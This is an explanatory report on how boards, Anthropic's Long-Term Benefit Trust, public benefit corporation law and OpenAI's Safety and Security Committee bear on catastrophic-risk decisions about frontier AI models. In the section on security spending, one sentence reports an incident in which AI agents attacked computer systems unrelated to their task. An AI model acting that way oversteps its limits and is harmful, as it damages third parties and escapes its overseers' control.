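# Governance safeguards for catastrophic-risk decisions at frontier AI companies

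## Why ordinary company boards may not guard against catastrophe

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build such models and decide, largely on their own authority, whether to train, use and sell them. Those choices affect catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and on how they test them.

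In 2023 Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees with the power, phased in over several years, to elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic said the Trust could, for example, push the company's leaders to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, to secure those models well enough to hold off nation states, and not to put being first to market "above all other objectives". The worry behind these examples is that a company with an ordinary board would skimp on testing and security to ship sooner.

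### Who decides, and when

A corporation's owners, its stockholders, elect the board of directors. The board picks the chief executive and oversees that person's work, and the chief executive and other leaders hire everyone else. Executives therefore make most choices about models, and only some reach the board. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published rules on which capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they call for and who decides, guarantees the board a vote in a narrower set of cases. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the board and the Trust must approve going ahead when the case for it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already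 impose.

Four kinds of decision matter most, and they come at different times. The first is whether to start a training run, which a company must decide before anyone knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company can also face the decision again partway through training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes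 requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

Companies often begin using a model internally before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release to people outside the company, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest at release, because that is when the model starts to earn money from customers.

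Spending on security isn't tied to a date. It is an awkward budget item because the company pays now and the return is a theft that never happens. Other safeguards present the same problem. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after a 2026 incident in which its AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

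### What ties directors to stockholders

Stockholders elect directors and can vote them out, so a board that holds back a profitable model has to explain the lost revenue to them. The people who would die or be ruined in a disaster have no vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes who filled the board's seven seats before the company listed its shares in November 2026. Holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and investors with preferred stock elected one. The Trust had the right to fill the other four seats, one of which was vacant. Without the Trust, stockholders would have chosen every director.

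Shareholders' votes are not always proportional to their investment, though, because many technology companies give their founders shares that carry extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in order to sell shares to the public, describes a similar arrangement, in which a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*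 (2026), but the investors who supplied it cannot outvote the founders. Such an arrangement lets a cautious founder ignore impatient shareholders, but at a company with no body like the Trust, it also means that nobody can vote out a reckless founder.

Lawsuits, like votes, give directors a reason to put stockholders first. Only stockholders can sue directors for breaching their duties. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, a July 2026 ruling from Delaware's Court of Chancery, the judge quotes the accepted rule that directors may consider other groups "only instrumentally", as a means to increase that value (Cook, 2026). So a director can justify safety testing because a scandal would hurt sales, but not solely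 because the testing would make strangers safer.

This constraint is looser in daily business than it sounds. Courts usually defer to directors who act honestly and inform themselves, so a board that delayed a model to protect the company's reputation would probably face little legal risk. The constraint is tighter when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

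Companies often pay directors in stock so that directors gain when stockholders do. A director with a large holding profits if an early release succeeds, but if it ends in disaster, the director can lose no more on the shares than they were worth. Anthropic's co-founders hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, by Lichtenberg's account, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledge weakens the motive to release early but doesn't remove it, because the amount they can give away still rises with the share price.

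### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a legal form that loosens these ties. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, a stated public purpose, and the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI completed its conversion to a PBC in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's directors.

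The PBC form permits directors to give up profit for the public's sake. Cook's ruling came in a suit by stockholders of a student lender, itself a PBC, whose board had approved a financing deal that would give control to two of its creditors. Cook held that a PBC's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, need not get the best available price when control changes hands, because the statute tells them to weigh other interests too. No Delaware court had decided the question before. A PBC's board could therefore turn down a high offer from a buyer it thought dangerous, or shelve a lucrative model, and say openly that it did so for the public's sake.

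The statute phrases the balance as a duty but does little to enforce it. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they are supposed to weigh. Someone harmed by a model might have a claim under ordinary injury law, but could not sue the board for striking the balance badly. Stockholders could, but they are the group least likely to complain that a company took too much risk with other people's lives in pursuit of profit. Even if they sue, a director is protected if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director an interested party. Because the statute sets no weights for the balance, it protects a board that releases a risky model about as much as one that waits.

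Anthropic said it added the Trust because PBC status legally allowed directors to consider the public but did not make them answer to anyone on the public's behalf. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers on the project, also cite the founders' view that AI companies had yet to face the external laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies.

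There is little evidence of how the boards of public benefit corporations (PBCs) behave under strain. The publicly traded PBCs that ABC News names, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and none sells a product that could plausibly cause mass death. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

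### Costs that fall on outsiders

The danger of relying on an ordinary company board depends on the gap between what the company stands to lose and what everyone else does. An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on a third party who never agreed to it, as with pollution. Customers, workers and suppliers can partly protect themselves by demanding better terms or walking away, but members of the public who have no dealings with the company can't do either. Anthropic based its case for unusual governance on this point. It argued that the greater the externalities, the worse the default arrangements serve people outside the company, and it thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology.

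An invented example shows how weighing costs and benefits can lead a company to a bad decision even when no one is careless. A company can release a model now or wait until it has better safeguards. Releasing now would earn it an extra $5 billion but add a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the company $1 trillion and everyone else $20 trillion.

| | The company | Society, company included |
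|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $21 trillion |
| Expected loss (0.1 percent of that) | $1 billion | $21 billion |
| Net result of releasing early | gain of $4 billion | loss of $16 billion |

The company releases early, although society would have done better if it had waited. The board has the right probability and makes no arithmetic error, but because it serves the stockholders, it has no reason to count the $20 trillion. On these figures, early release benefits the company as long as the added chance of disaster is below 0.5 percent, but it benefits society only if that chance is below about 0.024 percent. Between those two figures, a board that looks after its stockholders will make the wrong choice for everyone else.

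A worse disaster would not increase the company's expected loss. If the damage to outsiders were $200 trillion, the expected loss would still be $1 billion, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Some stockholders might object because they would bear part of the outside damage through their other investments, as would, for example, a pension fund with shares across the whole economy. But the rule Cook quotes ties directors to the value "created by the specific firm that the directors serve", which excludes the rest of the fund's portfolio.

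The example leaves out the benefits to outsiders. If early release brought them more than $16 billion worth of good, for instance through faster medical research, society should want it too. Anthropic also maintains that public benefit and commercial success seldom conflict in day-to-day decisions, and that its special arrangements are meant for extreme events. Companies do sometimes hold back against their commercial interests. Amodei describes the six-week training delay as very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission many times. But this is the company's own account, and such restraint lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to.

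### Where a safeguard can act

Safeguards can change the numbers in that example or how the board gets from those numbers to a decision. One option is to change who picks the directors. A director appointed by someone other than an investor has more freedom to take the $20 trillion into account, which is the idea behind both Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors.

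Even well-chosen directors cannot influence decisions that never reach them, so which decisions need their approval also matters. A company can require a vote of the board, or of a body such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, before it releases a model.

What directors are told matters just as much, because an estimate like the 0.1 percent usually comes from staff who report to the executives who want to ship. If the board were given an estimate of 0.02 percent, five times too low, society's expected loss would appear to be $4.2 billion, and even a board that counted the losses of every outsider would approve the release. In April 2026 Anthropic added a requirement for regular briefings of the Trust to its RSP.

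The $5 billion depends partly on what competitors do. Much of what a company gains by releasing early may be business that would otherwise go to them, so it loses less by waiting if they wait too. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI more acute.

Finally, the law can make the company pay for more of the harm it does to others, or forbid the release. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay $20 trillion in damages, so for the largest disasters, legal rules have to take effect before the model is trained or released.

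## Trustees who choose the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the company's seven directors but have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the listing documents in which Anthropic says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company almost entirely through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

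### How the trustees get their power

Anthropic set up a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim, in this case the public purpose in the company's charter. In an ordinary trust, by contrast, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, Anthropic's trustees must make sure that the company responsibly strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. That balance includes investors' returns, so the trustees could not ignore the cost of holding back a profitable model.

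The Trust's property is Anthropic's Class T stock, which gives it the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T when it closed a funding round in 2023, and only the Trust holds it. The stock carries no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder business. The Trust had 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when the company merged them into one without changing the Trust's rights.

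Anthropic phased in that power. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The steps depended on time and on how much money the company had raised, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years in any case. The company wanted room to correct an experimental design, and it thought a young company works best with few parties to consult. The board later grew to seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust gained the right to fill four of them in February 2026.

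Suppose the trustees learned that executives planned to release a model the trustees considered too dangerous. They could advise against it. If the directors they had chosen sided with the executives, the trustees could replace those directors, and the new majority could order a delay or replace the chief executive. But a company can release a model in a day, and finding qualified people willing to join the board during such a dispute would take longer.

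Early warning matters for that reason. Class T entitles the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice is weaker than a right of consent because the trustees have to act through their directors to stop a plan. Anthropic's safety framework, the RSP, goes somewhat further, with the briefings and the approval over marginal risk described earlier, and some power over outside reviewers. But the RSP is company policy, which is easier to change than the charter.

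Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. When a seat opens, the remaining trustees fill it by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to keep such a committee independent. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reported this in October 2026. An executive overseen by the directors chosen by the Trust can therefore learn in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint.

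The trust also needs someone who can hold the trustees to their task, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do so. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this clause, which does not mention members of the public. A worried long-term investor could in principle sue trustees for being too lax, but the company and its large stockholders are more likely to complain that trustees have obstructed the company. If the threat of a lawsuit influences the trustees at all, it probably makes them more lenient.

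### Who has served

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviews. They were:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the Trust's chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

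Only Shah was still a trustee in October 2026. By then, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

Their successors have come more from public life than from AI research. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, but he left the Trust before the autumn. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in mid-year. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the Trust, then counted three trustees: Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported a fourth. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security.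 The fifth place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

The Trust's directors have also changed. Jay Kreps, a software executive, joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, followed in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on April 14. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave directors appointed by the Trust a majority on the board. The company therefore met its four-year deadline about a year early.

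The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22. When loops described the board on October 7, the trustees had still not filled his seat. Only they had the right to fill it, so the company's stockholders were not responsible for those four and a half months of vacancy.

There is even some doubt about which directors Anthropic counted as the Trust's appointees in April. Its announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who had chosen him. loops infers that the Trust did, because that leaves the right number of seats for everyone else. Kingston first reached the same conclusion but later thought it more likely that the company had counted Daniela Amodei as the Trust's fourth appointee. A majority that depended on the company's own president would have been a much weaker check on management.

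The trustees say little in public, but Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, gives them a regular place to comment. The company assesses itself against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law, and the report ends with a commentary from the Trust. Anthropic publishes the report, so the commentary is not an independent channel for the trustees.

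### What one empty seat does

The vacancy mattered because of how votes could split on a seven-seat board. Suppose that, on the board as it stood before the listing, the Trust's directors all wanted to delay a model while the three directors elected by stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi) all wanted to release it.

| Trust seats filled | Votes to delay | Votes against | Outcome |
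|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 3 | The board orders a delay |
| Three | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie |
| Two | 2 | 3 | The motion fails |

The tie-break comes from the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026. According to loops, it applied as long as the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. With one Trust seat empty, Dario Amodei could therefore vote against the delay and then break the tie against it. He presumably could not have broken a tie on a motion to dismiss him.

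The Trust's appointees might well disagree about a particular model. On a full board they have a majority of only one vote, so they lose it if a single Trust director sides with management.

Anthropic replaced the September charter when it listed its shares, so the tie-break may no longer be in force. If it is, an empty Trust seat still gives the chief executive the deciding vote. If it isn't, a tied motion would fail. A tie would then block any release that needed the board's approval, but it would also prevent the board from delaying a release that executives could make on their own authority.

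The trustees may not be able to fill the fourth seat on their own, either. Zinner notes in a chart of voting rights after the listing that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If whoever must give that approval rejected the trustees' candidates, the board could be left evenly split.

### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic closed its listing on November 20, 2026, after the public bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That is more than the $81.3 billion first reported because the banks managing the sale used their option to buy additional shares. Seven business partners bought another $26 billion of stock privately: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner estimates that Anthropic keeps about $117 billion after fees and payments to selling stockholders.

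Companies that raise this much money usually give investors some control, but Anthropic divided its stock into five classes so that its investors got almost none.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the other three directors | None |
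| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class T and Class F percentages apply to different votes, so they can't be meaningfully added. The Trust can't use its Class T shares to vote on general stockholder business, and the founders' Class F shares carry no vote on the seats the Trust fills. Together, the Trust and the founders can elect the whole board.

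The founders gained most from the change. Investors with preferred stock used to elect one director. The general vote, which the founders control, now fills that seat. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company's stock, but issuing new stock cannot dilute their 50.1 percent of the vote.

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a majority of the seven founders directs the Class F vote, so any four are enough. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With only three founders left, two could control a majority of the general vote at one of the most valuable companies in the world.

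Outside investors have little leverage over Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, not counting a slight dilution from the banks' extra shares. Neither can vote on general matters. If they sell their shares to unaffiliated buyers, the shares become Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9 percent. Suppliers do have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

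Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with staggered elections like the US Senate's. Companies once commonly used this structure to slow hostile takeovers. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock after the founders had left could elect only a minority of the directors, and would have to wait years to do so.

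### Who can overrule the trustees

Accounts of how anyone could remove the Trust differ, partly because they describe different documents at different times.

In 2023 Anthropic expected to make most changes to the Trust by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also created what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not give the percentages. Morley and colleagues described the arrangement as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that identified an investor supermajority's power of termination as a key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

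loops read the September 2026 charter and found no such power in it. The charter did allow Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. These accounts can both be right. A trust has its own founding agreement, separate from the company's charter, and loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust over the trustees' objection had to be in that agreement, which was not public.

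The listing added employees as a new group of voters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees special stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. This stock became Class E, which Popular AI describes as carrying a vote on specified protections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share-offering filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

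On that reading, the founders cannot remove the check on their own, and outside investors cannot remove it without the founders. The Trust's strength now depends heavily on how large a majority of employees the founders need. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes any change to the structure as very hard because several parties would have to agree.

The shift from investors to insiders changes which conflicts the Trust is likely to withstand. It looks well protected against investors who want faster growth, but less so in a dispute where trustees think the founders are moving too fast, because the founders already hold one of the two sets of votes needed to overrule the trustees. The founders would still have to persuade thousands of colleagues to vote with them openly, and people who joined a company for its stated mission might refuse. But they might also agree. Employees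 hold stock or options in many technology companies, and in November 2023 an employee revolt at OpenAI, together with pressure from investors, helped return chief executive Sam Altman to his job four days after the board fired him, even though the employees had no special class of stock.

### How the other criticisms hold up

Critics could fairly call the Trust secretive for most of its life. For three years, outsiders had to piece together its powers from a company announcement, an article by the company's lawyers and successive versions of the charter. loops asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the Trust appeared to be a party, and said the voting agreement might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. If it did, the trustees had less freedom than the charter suggested.

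The listing made much more information about the Trust public. Securities law requires a company to tell investors who controls it, and the prospectus set out the trustees' terms, the method of replacing them and the rights of each class of stock. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the Trust opaque a month before the sale. Outsiders also can't learn from a prospectus how the trustees use the rules, including why Kreps's seat stayed empty for so long or what the trustees asked Narasimhan before they chose him.

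Critics have also questioned whether the trustees know enough about AI. Anthropic says they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Kingston found that in mid-2026 the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption reasonably well but had little expertise on alignment or on losing control of an AI system. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

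The answer depends on what trustees need to know. They choose directors and do not evaluate models, and Bernanke, who steered the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has more experience than most alignment researchers of acting under pressure on incomplete information. A lack of technical training also does not imply complacency. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Stubbs has since added a scientist with a background in security. Still, trustees have to recognise when a director has accepted a bad technical argument, which is hard without someone present who could have spotted the flaw. The directors do not supply that expertise. In October 2026 the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan, who came from pharmaceuticals, and Liddell, who came from government and business.

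Another objection is that the Trust can choose directors but may be unable to stop a model's release. Anthropic says the trustees have no role in management, so Bilanz overstated the Trust's formal power when it described the Trust as able to halt company decisions. The exception is marginal risk, where the RSP calls for the Trust's approval. Stokel-Walker reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, could not find an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring executives to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If a release never comes to a board vote, the directors chosen by the Trust cannot use their majority to block it.

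Anthropic never presented the Trust as a veto, and in 2023 it said it expected the Trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. The power to remove directors can also have an effect without being used, because a director who knows that the trustees are watching may raise a concern earlier. This is plausible, and stockholders influence ordinary boards in the same way. But such influence is very hard to observe. The trustees' visible acts so far are appointments, which would look much the same whether or not the threat of removal affected decisions.

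The design also relies on the trustees' character. Frazier calls the selection of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts". The company's board chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors, so the founders' original preferences may continue to shape the Trust long after the first group has left. Anthropic bars trustees from holding a financial stake in the company, which removes one obvious motive to side with management, but they could still do so out of friendship, a shared outlook or the wish to keep an influential post that comes up for renewal every year.

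### What foundation-owned companies show

The Trust is too young to show whether control by people without a financial stake lasts. Northern Europe has a much longer record of such control. Industrial foundations, which are nonprofits with no owners, hold controlling stakes in many large companies there. The best known is Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about three quarters of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but owns just over a quarter of its capital.

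*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundations kept their holdings longer, and their companies replaced managers less often and survived longer. Economists had expected foundation-owned companies to do worse than this, because nobody at the top gets rich when the company does well. Some of the difference may reflect how the companies came to be owned by foundations. A founder is more likely to leave a sound business to a foundation than a failing one, and a sound business would probably have lasted anyway.

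Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2013) avoided part of that problem in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. They followed 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured what they called managerial distance, roughly how far a foundation's board stood apart from the running of its company. Companies whose foundations kept more distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen argued that distance made a foundation's board look at the company as an outside owner would, attentive to results and less attached to the people in charge.

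Anthropic's trustees have some of this distance, since they own no stock and choose other people to serve as directors. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured profitability. Distance helped the Danish boards judge managers by a number that accountants calculate every year. Trustees have no such number for catastrophic risk, and a company can take large risks for years before any harm appears.

A foundation may also use its control to speed a company up, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025. The company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs, and the foundation, which wanted it to compete harder, pressed for faster changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chairman and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chairman took over the company's board. The foundation's control of the votes was enough to replace most of the board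 within weeks.

Danish foundations are also more secure than the Trust. A public authority supervises them, and a company's managers and employees cannot vote to abolish them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for its own staff and advisers with dividends from its shares, while the Trust's single share pays nothing.

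## A nonprofit committee that can halt releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release, which Anthropic's trustees have no general power to do. The SSC has no executives on it and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Two state attorneys general supervise the Foundation, much as a public authority supervises Denmark's industrial foundations. OpenAI agreed to most of these arrangements in October 2025, two years after the nonprofit's board tried and failed to use a much larger power.

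### The dismissal of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors backed the decision, which they had the legal right to make. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within four days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

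A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is worth little if employees will leave with him. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman, but if the researchers had left too, the nonprofit would have had little left to control. The episode is weaker evidence about how a dispute over safety would go. The board gave employees almost no explanation for the dismissal, and a law firm that later reviewed it for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about dangerous products. More employees might have supported the directors if they had named a specific danger.

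The consumer group Public Citizen drew a harsher conclusion in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, telling the two attorneys general that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month.

The SSC's power to delay a model is easier to use than the power to fire the chief executive, which the board tried to use in 2023. Nobody loses a job over a delay, and the company can still sell the model later, so employees have less reason to revolt.

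### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the nonprofit to run charities in health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because both oversee charities, and the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general has this authority because she represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity, so in this case she represents everyone.

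Both officials eventually agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the commitments made to California, and Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. The restructuring ended OpenAI's cap on investors' profits but kept the nonprofit in charge of choosing directors.

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation can also remove directors. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell a material part of its assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new stock with voting rights on directors.

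Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and other critics of the restructuring, read the company's charter. According to the group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), stockholders also kept the power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

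OpenAI's most unusual commitment is that its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against stockholders' financial interests as a PBC's directors usually do. In the earlier example, a director bound by this rule could not count the $5 billion gain from early release as a benefit to stockholders, and would have to count the harm to outsiders. But the director might still sincerely argue that early release serves the mission, because revenue pays for research that helps humanity or because OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals.

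Public officials can enforce these promises, whereas only the company and large, long-standing stockholders can enforce those made by Anthropic's trustees. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent.

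Neither attorney general has a vote on whether to release a model, and receiving notice does not give them a veto. The Foundation's board may even decide to give up its Class N stock, but three weeks' notice is long enough to ask a court to intervene. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also act under charity law if the SSC approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would need to know the committee's reasons, which it is not required to publish.

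### What the committee can do

When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May 2024, the committee was only to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer. In September the board gave the committee its own authority. Kolter became chair, and Altman left the committee.

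The 2025 agreements turned that internal decision into a promise to the states. The committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security as it develops and deploys models, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval. It can demand safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow the release.

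The committee's chair may not serve on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair also receives any safety information the company's directors receive, but this helps only if executives tell the directors what has gone wrong.

Company executives have no stated power to overrule the committee. The Foundation's full board is more likely to weaken the committee, because it gave the committee its authority and could presumably narrow it. The board would have to notify California's attorney general before making any material change.

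### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He added that on many other occasions its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had delayed a model. He said that the company had not pushed back.

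When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two delays Kolter described under oath are some evidence that it has, so they at least partly answer this criticism.

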